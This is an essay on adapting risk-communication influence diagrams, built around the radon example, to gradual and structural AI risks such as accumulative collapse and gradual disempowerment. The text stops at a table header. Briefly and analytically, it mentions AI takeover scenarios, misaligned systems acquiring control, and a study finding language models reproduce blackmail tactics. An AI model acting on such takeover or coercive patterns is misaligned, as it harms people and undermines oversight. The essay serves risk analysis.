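# Showing gradual and structural AI risks in expert influence diagrams

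## What is an expert influence diagram, and how is it used?

An expert influence diagram is a graph that summarises what specialists know about a hazard. Its nodes represent the choices people can make, the uncertainties, and the outcomes people care about. Its arrows show which nodes influence which others. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams around 1980 as a compact way to represent decisions under uncertainty. Researchers who study how to inform people about hazards later also used them to study public understanding. They draw a diagram from expert knowledge, interview members of the public, and look for places where the public's beliefs differ from the diagram.

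They have done this for radon, vaccines, floods, breast implants and dozens of other subjects. Advanced artificial intelligence would be harder. Accounts of how AI could end in catastrophe often focus on misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, or misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Some lead up to a sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans in a short, identifiable episode. Others have no such episode, but people gradually lose influence over the economy and the state, competition wears safeguards down, or many systems fail together because they share a flaw. An expert diagram of AI catastrophe would need to include these slower and more diffuse paths without making sudden takeover look like the correct answer.

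### The mental models approach

A mental model is a person's beliefs about how something works, which they use to predict what will happen. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* notes that these beliefs are simplified and often wrong, but they still guide choices. For example, people's beliefs about what causes climate change predicted which policies against it they preferred. Earlier risk communicators paid little attention to mental models. According to *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory*, they assumed that audiences knew nothing beforehand and needed only risk estimates.

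Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, became the standard example of what goes wrong. In a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. In *Risk Perceptions* (1997), Ann Bostrom compares that ranking with polls from about the same time, in which the public was far more concerned about chemical waste and water pollution. Interviews can show what people think radon is, which a ranking cannot. In interviews, many people turned out to think it was a lasting contaminant, like the poisons at a toxic waste site, when in fact a householder can get rid of it without much trouble.

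The mental models approach is a method for finding such beliefs and writing messages that address them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it about thirty years ago, and four of them described it in a book, *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach*. One of its chapters, *Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001), starts from the norm that a message should concentrate on what people need to know and do not already know. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues argue that communicators break this norm all the time because they ask technical experts what the public should hear and then pass the draft around the office for approval.

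*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of the method's track record, describes the work's five steps as follows.

1. **Expert model.** Researchers consult experts and the literature and draw the influence diagram.
2. **Open interviews.** They ask people from the intended audience to talk about the hazard in their own words, and compare what they hear with the diagram.
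3. **Confirmatory survey.** A questionnaire goes to a larger sample, because a handful of long interviews cannot show how common a belief is.
4. **Message design.** The researchers draft a brochure, video or other message around the gaps and errors that matter.
5. **Evaluation.** They try the message on its audience and revise it.

*Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Morgan and Fischhoff, 2023, in Issues in Science and Technology) also lists five steps, but it has no separate survey and splits making the diagram into two steps, finding out which science bears on the audience's decisions and then organising it. One team that studied beliefs about a genetically engineered potato did only the expert model and the interviews. The approach has also spread beyond settled hazards. *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin,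 2014) adapted it to public decisions about emerging technologies, which is the closest of these uses to AI.

### What the nodes and arrows mean

A decision node stands for a choice somebody can make, such as whether to test a house for radon. An uncertainty node, or chance node, stands for something whose value nobody knows for sure. An outcome node stands for what the decision-maker cares about. To calculate with the diagram, analysts fill the outcome node with numbers for how good or bad each result would be, and then call it a utility node. The same three types appear in quite distant fields, for instance in *Capturing Ecosystem Services, Stakeholders' Preferences and Trade-Offs in Coastal Aquaculture Decisions*.

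An arrow from A to B means that knowing A should change what one predicts about B. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff give the example of age and severe COVID-19. The arrow doesn't show whether the effect is large, whether more of A means more or less of B, or whether A is enough to cause B. The relationship need not be strictly causal. Bayesian networks are closely related to influence diagrams and are built from chance nodes. *Increased Use of Bayesian Network Models Has Improved Environmental Risk Assessments* treats their arrows as causal but allows the numbers behind them to come from non-causal associations. Arrows into a decision node instead show what the person knows when choosing.

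The missing arrows commit the experts to more. If no arrow runs directly from soil gas to lung cancer, whoever drew the diagram is claiming that soil gas harms people only by way of the air in the house, so that somebody who knew the exposure would learn nothing further about the cancer risk from the soil. For a fixed set of choices *d*, the whole diagram amounts to the equation

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid d)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

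where the parents of a node are the nodes with arrows into it. Each uncertain quantity needs only a table of its own chances given its parents, and the product of the tables gives the chance of any complete state of affairs.

The arrow runs from radon level to test result, but a householder can also use it to infer the radon level from the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one house in ten has a high radon level, and that a test flags nine in ten of those houses and, by mistake, one in ten of the others. Out of 100 houses, the test will flag nine with high levels and nine without. A householder whose house is flagged should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it has a high level from 10% to 50%.

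No path along the arrows may return to its start. Paths may split and meet again (the Bayesian network article calls this a closed loop and permits it), but a node may not be its own ancestor. As the equation shows, filling in the probabilities for B requires the state of A. If A also depends on B, there is nowhere to begin, and multiplying the separate tables may not give a coherent set of probabilities. Many real causes do form cycles, and the usual way to represent them in this notation is with time slices. Each slice is a copy of the same variables at one date, so A today affects B tomorrow, and B tomorrow affects A the day after.

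Across the types above, the notation allows a node to represent either an event or a level. An event node stands for something that either happens or doesn't, such as a person developing lung cancer or an AI system escaping control. A level node stands for a quantity that can be higher or lower, such as the radon in a cubic metre of air or the share of decisions that humans review. Analysts usually divide a level into a few intervals, and sometimes into only two, above and below a limit. A level node with two states looks just like an event node, so a reader can no longer tell that the quantity rose gradually over years.

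### The radon diagram

Radon forms as uranium in rock and soil decays. It moves through the ground with other gases and enters houses through cracks and gaps in the foundation. Indoors, it builds up where ventilation is poor. Radon decays into radioactive particles that people breathe in. Some lodge in the lungs, where their radiation can cause cancer, and smokers are at much greater risk. A householder can test the air and, if the radon level is high, seal the openings or install a fan that draws the gas out from under the floor. The table shows a simplified version of this as an influence diagram.

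| Node | Type | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Radon in the soil gas | Uncertainty (level) | none |
| Openings in the foundation | Uncertainty (level) | none |
| Ventilation | Uncertainty (level) | none |
| Indoor radon before any repair | Uncertainty (level) | soil gas, openings, ventilation |
| Test the house? | Decision | none |
| Test result | Uncertainty (level) | decision to test, indoor radon before repair |
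| Repair the house? | Decision | test result |
| Indoor radon afterwards | Uncertainty (level) | indoor radon before repair, decision to repair |
| Hours spent at home | Uncertainty (level) | none |
| Future exposure | Uncertainty (level) | indoor radon afterwards, hours at home |
| Smoking | Uncertainty (level) | none |
| Lung cancer | Uncertainty (event) | future exposure, smoking |
| Health and money | Outcome | lung cancer, decision to test, decision to repair |

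Indoor radon appears twice because a single node would put a circle in the diagram. The radon level affects the test, the test affects the repair, and the repair affects the radon level. Splitting the node by date removes the circle and adds only one line, since a householder typically repairs once. A process that repeated many times would need a new copy of its variables for each round.

Radon is an easy hazard to draw, even though nearly everything in the table is a level. A physical substance moves in one direction, from ground to lung, and one person can interrupt it. The harm at the end is an event that a doctor can diagnose.

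### How researchers build the diagram

In *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, another chapter of the 2001 book, Morgan and colleagues explain that no single specialist need know everything in the diagram, and that making it can force experts to think systematically about the structure of their own field. They also warn that experts know a great deal that is too detailed or irrelevant for the people who will get the message. The decisions the diagram should inform limit what goes into it. A householder's radon diagram has a node for testing, while a diagram for the officials who write building codes would include other decisions and probably other causes.

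An analyst can start an influence diagram in several ways. In the assembly method, experts list every factor they think matters, and the analyst then links the factors and removes those that affect nothing of interest. An analyst can also follow the hazard from exposure to effects, as the radon table does. Bostrom describes risky processes in much this way, as exposure, effects, perception and valuation, and describes risk management as a change to one or more of them. Or the analyst can start with a scenario of how things went wrong and ask at each step what had to be true for it to continue. The starting point affects what kinds of nodes the diagram contains. Following exposure suits hazards that have something to follow, and it tends to produce nodes that represent levels. Starting with a scenario tends to produce event nodes, because a scenario is a series of events.

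An expert diagram also depends on which experts take part. Bostrom cites a survey in which life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste to be riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants. She also cites a list of mistakes that experts sometimes make, including relying on too little data, trusting an analysis too much, and leaving out whole components of a risk, such as human error and common-mode failures, in which several parts of a system fail together from one cause. An expert diagram can have the same omissions, and lay people who mention a missing factor will then seem to be off topic.

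The method has a partial safeguard against this. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff want researchers to add to the diagram any factors that lay people raised in the interviews, and to bring in more specialists if the team lacks the knowledge to do so. They report that farmers in Kenya were rejecting a chemical dip meant to make poultry carcasses safer. The experts had not known that consumers avoided treated birds because they feared the chemicals, so the diagram needed correcting as well as the public's beliefs.

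### How interviews are compared with the diagram

The interviewer starts with an open request, such as asking the person to say whatever they know about radon, and asks narrower questions only later to avoid planting ideas. Coders then match each statement in the transcript to the diagram. They match "It comes up through the basement" to the route from soil gas to indoor air. "It soaks into the walls and stays there for good" is not in the diagram, and the coders record it as a misconception. A remark about house prices may be missing from the diagram but not wrong, and someone has to decide what to do with it.

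Three measures go back to the radon study that Bostrom, Fischhoff and Granger Morgan published in 1992. Completeness, or the coverage score, is the share of the expert diagram's nodes that a respondent mentions. Accuracy is how much of what the respondent says agrees with the experts. Specificity is the level of detail, which can differ between correct answers such as "it gets in from outside" and "it gets in through cracks in the foundation slab". Someone who names 10 nodes of a 40-node diagram has a coverage score of 25%, whichever 10 they are. A pathway that the experts divided into many nodes therefore counts for more than one they drew with two.

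Designers then use the comparison to choose what goes into the survey and the message. To evaluate radon brochures, Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluating Risk Communications*, used a 58-item true-false test that let people say how sure they were. Some items came from the expert concepts and some from common misconceptions. Interviews and questionnaires usually reveal far more gaps than a short message can fill, so Morgan and colleagues, in the chapter *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, have designers set priorities before writing.

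Lay people usually don't see the diagram. They get a brochure, an information sheet or, in one Mexican study, a comic book about carbon monoxide. A few researchers have tried graphics or a flow chart. The diagram affects the public indirectly, through the questions interviewers ask, the answers coders count as knowledge, and the topics included in the message. Someone reading the brochure has no way of noticing that the diagram left out a cause.

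### How well the approach has been tested

Researchers have applied the method much more often than they have tested it. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* reports a February 2014 literature search that found over 100 papers using the approach, only 12 of which tested a finished message. The abstract describes all 12 as tests against a control, but a later tally in the paper counts only eight with a control. The other four compared versions of the same message, readers' knowledge before and after, or scores with a 50% benchmark.

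Five of the 12 reported assigning people to groups at random. One of those, on transplanting animal organs into humans, compared text with graphics and had no outside control, which leaves four randomised comparisons with something other than the method's own product:

- American students learned more about radon from the new brochures than from the control material.
- Swiss adults learned more about mobile phone masts from the new booklet, but one of the texts it had to beat was about an abbey.
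- In a German trial of two contraception brochures, both groups of young women learned, and the review's table shows no difference between them in knowledge, attitudes or intentions.
- American girls who watched a video about sexually transmitted disease knew no more afterwards than those given a book or a brochure, yet clinical tests over the following six months found disease about twice as often in the control groups.

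The last result is the most impressive of the four and also the hardest to attribute to the method. The researchers wrote the book to contain the same information as the video, so the choice of content can hardly explain the difference between those two groups. The reviewers suspect that the video format played a part.

Elsewhere the reviewers found mostly gains in knowledge, and no sign that the method's inventors, who were involved in seven of the studies, got better results than anyone else. They acknowledge that the same team usually writes both the message and the knowledge test, which favours its own message whenever the rival brochure covers different ground. They also note that studies rarely explain how the rival brochure was developed, and that disappointing trials may never have been published. *Designing Risk Communications* (Atman, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994) offers more limited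 support: according to the review, its radon brochures covered no more of the subject than seven existing ones but were better structured. Overall, the approach seems a sensible way to write a brochure, with modest evidence that it works better than a competent alternative.

None of these 12 studies tested the diagram itself. A test would have two groups of experts diagram the same hazard independently, then check whether the resulting interviews, scores and messages differed. The omission does little harm for radon, because physicists can measure the gas and epidemiologists can count the cancers, so a badly wrong diagram would eventually conflict with the data. An expert diagram of AI catastrophe could not be checked against a similar record of past cases, because none exists.

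## What makes some AI risks gradual or structural, and what about them is hard to draw?

"Gradual" describes how fast a harm arrives, and "structural" describes where it comes from. The two ideas come from separate arguments and cause different problems for someone drawing a diagram, but they are easy to confuse because many accounts of AI risk involve both.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, people who discussed harm from AI mostly sorted it into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses a system unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third category, structure. Technology can change the incentives of many actors at once, and existing incentives can push developers and users into dangerous choices, even when nobody is malicious and no machine malfunctions. Their historical example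 is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as their builders intended, but the schedules interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped to cause the war and widen it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted this perspective because talk of accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies such as better engineers or tougher punishments. They suggest asking what would have happened if one person or organisation had behaved differently. In a plain case of accident or misuse, the risk would have fallen a good deal, but in many other cases it would have stayed about the same. They compare these other cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

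Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies each have a 30% chance of releasing a dangerous system this year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If one company becomes perfectly careful, the chance falls only to about 96%. Competition could cancel even that small reduction, since the careful company may lose its customers to the other nine.

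Structural causes can also lie behind what looks like an ordinary accident. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

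### Decisive and accumulative risk

The other distinction concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a risk decisive if the catastrophe would come through an abrupt, large-scale event. In the standard thought experiment, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. She calls a risk accumulative if smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The decisive case starts with one system whose effects spread everywhere at once, whereas the accumulative case involves many ordinary systems that each damage some part of society, and damage to one part weakens the others.

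Kasirzadeh makes this distinction because researchers usually study disinformation, surveillance and job losses separately from existential risk, so they may miss how these harms add up. In her example, set in 2040, fake media, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have weakened institutions over many years. A cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

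Her accumulative path is therefore slow for most of its length and ends in a sudden collapse. It is narrower than gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose their influence over the economy and the state without any collapse. An expert diagram that included only her path would leave out that possibility.

Her distinction also doesn't line up with the one between accident, misuse and structure. A structural risk can lead to sudden disaster. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack, and AI might help a state's rivals find the missiles and submarines it would retaliate with. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that even a defensively minded state might then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the war that followed need not involve any AI weapons. Misalignment risks can also develop slowly. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a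 forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, mentions stories in which competent, well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind. The systems turn out to have the wrong aims, but they never have to seize control.

### Triggers and the conditions behind them

Philosophers have more exact terms for what sets off the avalanche and for the slope. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes, which come before an effect and regularly lead to it, from structuring causes, which make the trigger produce that effect. Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, uses an older example of Dretske's, in which pressing a switch is the trigger and the wiring determines whether a light comes on or a bell rings. In the Uber crash, a person in the car's path was the trigger. The disabled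 brake was a structuring cause because it made the encounter end in a collision instead of a stop.

Haslanger's *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2015) retells Alan Garfinkel's example of a class graded on a curve, which shows why the trigger of an outcome can be a poor explanation of it. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. The quality of her exam doesn't fully explain her grade, because there would still have been only one A if everyone had written an exam like hers. She got it because she wrote the best exam in a class where only one person could get an A. Similarly, in a market that rewards whoever releases first, hasty testing may explain why one company won the race, but not why the market was going to reward some company for haste.

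Ross gives good grounds for treating a background condition, like the grading curve or the market, as an ordinary node. On the account of causation she adopts, X is a cause of Y if changing X would change Y, given certain background conditions. A social structure can be a cause in this sense. If a city cancels the only early bus and a factory worker loses his job because he can't get to his shift, "bus available" is a variable with two values, and restoring the bus would have saved the job. Structure and individual choice are then interacting causes, like the battery and switch of a torch, each of which matters only if the other is in place.

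An influence diagram can represent this with two arrows into the same node. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, again with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance of a huge cyberattack in the next decade. Such an attack has a 1% chance of causing collapse in a resilient society and a 40% chance in a weakened one. If nothing else can cause a collapse, its overall chance is 0.1% in the resilient society and 4% in the weakened one, even though the trigger is the same. The probability table behind the collapse node can capture this difference. But the two arrows look alike, so a reader can't see that the attack took an afternoon and the weakening took 20 years.

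Structural causes tend to be fairly fixed. They also tend to lie outside the process they limit, which Ross thinks is partly why people overlook them. Someone drawing a diagram of AI risk may likewise take competition between companies for granted, although a law or treaty could weaken it. Haslanger adds that a structure is more than a set of background conditions, because we often want to know why those constraints exist. A diagram that includes a node for competitive pressure but no arrows leading into it doesn't explain why that pressure exists.

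Adding those arrows creates a new problem, because competition and AI companies' choices affect each other. In many of Ross's cases, individuals can't change the structure in the time that matters, as when the factory worker can't restore the bus route by Monday. But AI companies can change the competition they face within months, for example by announcing an early release.

### Is "structural" too broad to be a category?

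Some people who find the idea of structural risk useful have doubts about treating it as a category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* presents structure as a way of looking at any risk, so on that view it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In a later comment, the post's author wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that a category for harms that come "mostly" from incentives seemed unnecessary and confusing.

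"Structural" also has unrelated uses. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that language models reproduce coercive tactics such as blackmail because they learn from the record of human bargaining. This claim is mainly about what models learn, and it would hold even if only one company made them.

Commenting on David Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), Rohin Shah writes that "structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Krueger calls this a good point, but worries that without the structural framing, people will think developers simply need to be more careful and will miss the incentives that discourage caution.

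The best reply to the objection is to keep Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question but drop the separate box for structural risks. Their question is whether a single actor could greatly reduce the risk by behaving differently, and it can be asked of any cause, even when malice or incompetence is also involved. In a diagram, "structural" would then describe certain nodes and arrows. Competitive pressure, for example, would be a node with arrows into both the misalignment and misuse branches. A few outcomes would still need their own path. For instance, AI could make it cheaper to run a giant company and so lead to monopolies without any accident or misuse.

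### What is hard to draw

Influence diagrams can show more than discrete chains of events, so slow risks must be hard to draw for some other reason. The diagram for radon is easy to follow, although the exposure is continuous and the disease appears years later. *Of Humean Bondage* includes the logician John Venn's 1866 suggestion that people replace the "chain of causation" with a "rope of causation", and an influence diagram can show the many strands of such a rope.

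Feedback is hard to draw because influence diagrams forbid closed loops. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance. Experts can avoid the loop by using time slices, which show the same variables at successive times. David Lewis's discussion of a feedback howl in *Causation* suggests why this is legitimate. The sound in the air keeps up the signal in the wires, and the signal keeps up the sound. Lewis says the howl causes itself only "piecemeal", with earlier parts causing later ones, so no part causes itself. Time slices follow the same pattern, but experts need to know which way the influence runs to draw them. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be using it because they are isolated, or both. Li, Jiang and Liu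 (2026) warn in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that timing alone can't settle this.

**Many decision-makers** are hard to show in an influence diagram, because it usually shows one decision-maker's choices and treats everyone else's as uncertainties. That works for a householder with a radon problem, but AI companies choose partly by guessing what their rivals will do, and their rivals do the same. If the diagram takes one company's point of view, readers may think that company could solve the problem alone. Showing every company's choices as uncertainties can make it look as though no one is making decisions.

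A **shared cause** is easy to draw as one node with several arrows leaving it, but harder when the diagram has a separate branch for each kind of risk. For example, rushed safety testing could lead to the release of a misaligned system and could also let a dangerous tool reach a criminal. Showing rushed testing in both branches makes one cause look like two, while showing it in only one leaves out its effect on the other risk.

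**Contested endpoints** make it hard to finish a branch of the diagram, because experts may disagree about whether a slow change is a catastrophe, or even a harm. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread worldwide, but weaker evidence that it would be permanent. For smaller changes, experts may disagree about whether there is any harm at all. Li and colleagues cite studies in which people felt briefly less lonely after using AI companions, so growing reliance on a chatbot shouldn't automatically count as harm.

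**Readers can do little about some AI risks on their own**, which makes those risks hard to draw because the mental models approach builds its diagrams around the audience's choices. A householder worried about radon, for example, can install a fan. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that many significant risks from AI need coordinated action, so a member of the public can do little beyond voting or campaigning. Risks that aren't structural can pose the same difficulty, since a member of the public can't stop a misaligned superintelligence either. A diagram for engineers or regulators could include more choices.

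Of these five, only feedback breaks a rule of the notation, and time slices offer a way around it. Many of the remaining problems come from drafting habits, especially naming nodes after dramatic events. Li and colleagues argue that people underestimate harms that build up through everyday use because they focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents. They haven't measured this effect, but it could plausibly shape a diagram too. Someone starting from the end of Kasirzadeh's story might draw five nodes for the cyberattack, the blackouts, the crash, the riots and the wars, and only one, called "weakened society", for the decades before them. They could just as easily have drawn level nodes for the grid's spare capacity, unemployment and trust in official announcements.

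The same habit can make sudden takeover look simpler than it is. In Kasirzadeh's account of the paperclip system, more computing power makes the system more capable, and greater capability helps it get more computing power. This is also a feedback loop, but a single node called "AI system escapes control" doesn't show it.

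## How can gradual disempowerment be drawn when its causes reinforce one another?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a machine learning conference paper, developed the idea as an alternative to stories of abrupt takeover. The scenario can happen without a sudden jump in AI capability or a system that plots to seize power. But it requires losses of influence in one part of society to cause losses in another that then add to the first, and influence diagrams don't allow such loops.

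### The argument

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours breaks the argument into six claims in a profile of the problem, 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments roughly serve human interests. They also produce wars and pollution, but people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under them.
2. Several things keep these systems in line. People vote and choose what to buy, and the systems need human labour and thinking.
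3. A system that relies more on AI and less on people will serve people less well.
4. AI may win key roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly than people do, which could pull the system further from what people want.
5. When one system drifts, others become more likely to drift too. Powerful businesses, for example, have often influenced governments.
6. People could lose their influence step by step, perhaps permanently. In the extreme case, humanity could die out.

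The argument depends mostly on the second claim. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post by a co-author of the paper, argues more strongly that, to the extent that civilisation serves humans, it does so mostly because humans are extremely useful to it. For instance, a government funded by income tax loses revenue when its people are too ill to work, but one funded by taxes from data centres would not.

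Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. In 80,000 Hours' scenario, a financial firm's AI traders beat human traders, and politicians win elections with AI advisers. These early users gain power, so their competitors copy them. Later, a company board tries to overrule its AI and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials who want to change a public service find they no longer understand the systems running it.

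### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, covers the economy, culture and the state in turn. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything earned above that. AI might produce most of what people watch and read, but people with money would still decide what sells. A few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. An open question in the notes is why they would compete so hard that they lost power themselves, especially if honest AI advisers could warn them.

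The author concludes that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. The author thinks scenarios in which everyone loses power even though the AI is technically aligned are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. That figure is a guess, but the distinction between these scenarios matters for a diagram.

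Each of these objections has a reply. Capital brings in an income only while the state enforces property rights, and people who live on dividends have no wage to fall back on if that income stops. What people watch and read helps form their tastes, so consumer demand is a weak check on whoever produces culture. And leaders may knowingly accept a bargain that gives them power for their own lifetimes and leaves the loss of control to their successors. The first two objections each defend one part of society by assuming that another stays intact, and the argument for gradual disempowerment puts that assumption in doubt.

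But links between the economy, culture and the state can also help people keep their influence. Voters can protect their incomes, and secure incomes help them organise politically. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit's scenario and Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario include only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects some people to interpret what is happening, organise against it and sometimes reverse it, while others organise against them. His evidence is mostly historical, such as how armies and inventors have influenced each other, and he uses it as illustration rather than proof. His argument is a good reason to include resistance in the diagram, though it doesn't show that resistance would be strong enough to prevent disempowerment.

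A slow problem gives people time to respond only if they notice what is happening. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* supports another objection, that the problem can wait, by suggesting that people will understand it better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help them respond. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that with military AI, the loss of control could be so subtle that people might not detect it before they had ceded authority.

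The notes also describe a stronger version of the scenario, which their author found more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and their systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. People get used to letting these systems spend a growing share of the economy on worthless aims, and prefer AI that plays down the danger. The author doubts that such mild misalignment would last, since millions of very capable AI systems would be working to remove it. If it did last, misalignment would matter throughout this path, but no takeover would ever happen.

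### Turning the argument into nodes and arrows

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls gradual loss of control non-linear, yet outlines it as a chain. The hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is humans losing autonomy. The outline has no arrow from lost autonomy back to either earlier step, and it treats decades of labour displacement as a single event.

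A version closer to the argument would use level nodes. The table gives one possible set.

| Level node | What a high value means | Arrows come from | Arrow that closes a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of work | AI does most paid work and routine decisions | AI capability, competition | none |
| Need for people | Institutions would fail without human workers | AI's share of work | none |
| Economic influence | What people earn, own and buy shapes what gets made | need for people | from cultural and political influence |
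| Cultural influence | People shape the ideas and stories they live by | AI's share of work, economic influence | none |
| Political influence | Votes and protests change what governments do | need for people, economic influence, cultural influence | none |

Every arrow runs downwards except the two in the last column, which close loops. One runs from cultural to economic influence, because what people value affects what they buy and which jobs they hand to machines. The other starts from political influence, because governments set taxes and enforce property rights. Which arrow "closes" a loop depends on where the reader starts, so the label only marks where a plain influence diagram would break its rule against loops.

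The objections then become disagreements about particular nodes and arrows. Someone who trusts in capital thinks the arrow from "need for people" to economic influence is weak. Someone who blames misalignment would add a node for how faithfully AI systems serve people, with arrows from it to all three kinds of influence. Jedlička would add a node for organised resistance, with an arrow from lost influence to it and another from it back to influence.

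A node for human influence also needs to specify which people it covers. If 1% of the population gains all the influence that the other 99% lose, a node for total human influence would show no change. Separate nodes for the influence of most people and the influence of a small elite would let experts distinguish rule by a few from a world in which no human is in charge.

The nodes also have to measure influence, which is different from how much people use AI. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and social life. But *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered, and many would be glad of the help. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, counts deferring to an AI as disempowering only when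 it has certain effects, such as leaving the person with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that aren't their own.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, describe a decision in terms of coalitions, which researchers could count. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the decision together, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

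A five-member committee that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, since any three members can carry a vote. With five humans, all ten are entirely human. Replacing one human with an AI system leaves four all-human coalitions, and replacing a second leaves one. The third replacement looks like the first two, but it leaves no all-human coalition and gives the AI systems control, since the three of them can now carry any vote alone.

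Humans can also lose influence without losing votes. Moon and Boudreaux include AI agenda control, in which AI systems shape which options reach the humans. All five committee members could still be human while an AI chose the three proposals they saw. A level node based only on who votes wouldn't capture this, so a diagram would need a second node for who sets the options.

### A loop with two variables

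The effect of a closing arrow is easiest to see with only economic and political influence. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is full influence, and both start at 0.90. In every period, each falls by 0.1 times the other's shortfall from 1. The numbers are invented, and the rule is

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-0.1\,(1-p_t),\qquad p_{t+1}=p_t-0.1\,(1-e_t)$$

where *e* is economic influence, *p* is political influence and *t* counts the periods. In the first period, each falls by 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.01, to 0.89. The shortfall is now 0.11, so the next fall is slightly larger. Because the two variables start equal, they stay equal, and the shortfall grows by 10% a period.

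Without the arrow from economic to political influence, political influence stays at 0.90, so economic influence falls by 0.01 every period.

| Periods | Economic shortfall with the loop | Economic shortfall without the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 24 | 0.98 | 0.34 |

The two cases differ by one arrow, but after 24 periods people have lost nearly all their economic influence in one and about a third in the other. After five periods, the cases are only 0.01 apart, a difference too small to detect with any realistic measure of influence. Experts would have to use their understanding of how money and politics affect each other to decide whether to draw the arrow, long before there was enough data to settle the question.

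Something outside the loop has to start the decline, because if both variables began at 1.00, the loop alone would never lower either of them. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that outside cause is AI replacing human labour and thinking. A diagram that included only the loop would show why losses grow but omit what starts them.

Resistance changes the result a great deal. If people win back half of what the loop takes in each period, the shortfall grows by 5% instead of 10% and reaches 0.32 after 24 periods. If they win back more than the loop takes, the shortfall shrinks. Jedlička's complaint therefore affects the diagram's result as well as its realism, because leaving out an arrow for resistance amounts to setting its strength to zero.

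### Four ways to draw the loop

Four notations could represent this example. They differ in what they let experts calculate.

| Notation | The example in this notation | Reproduces the 0.98? | Handles probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
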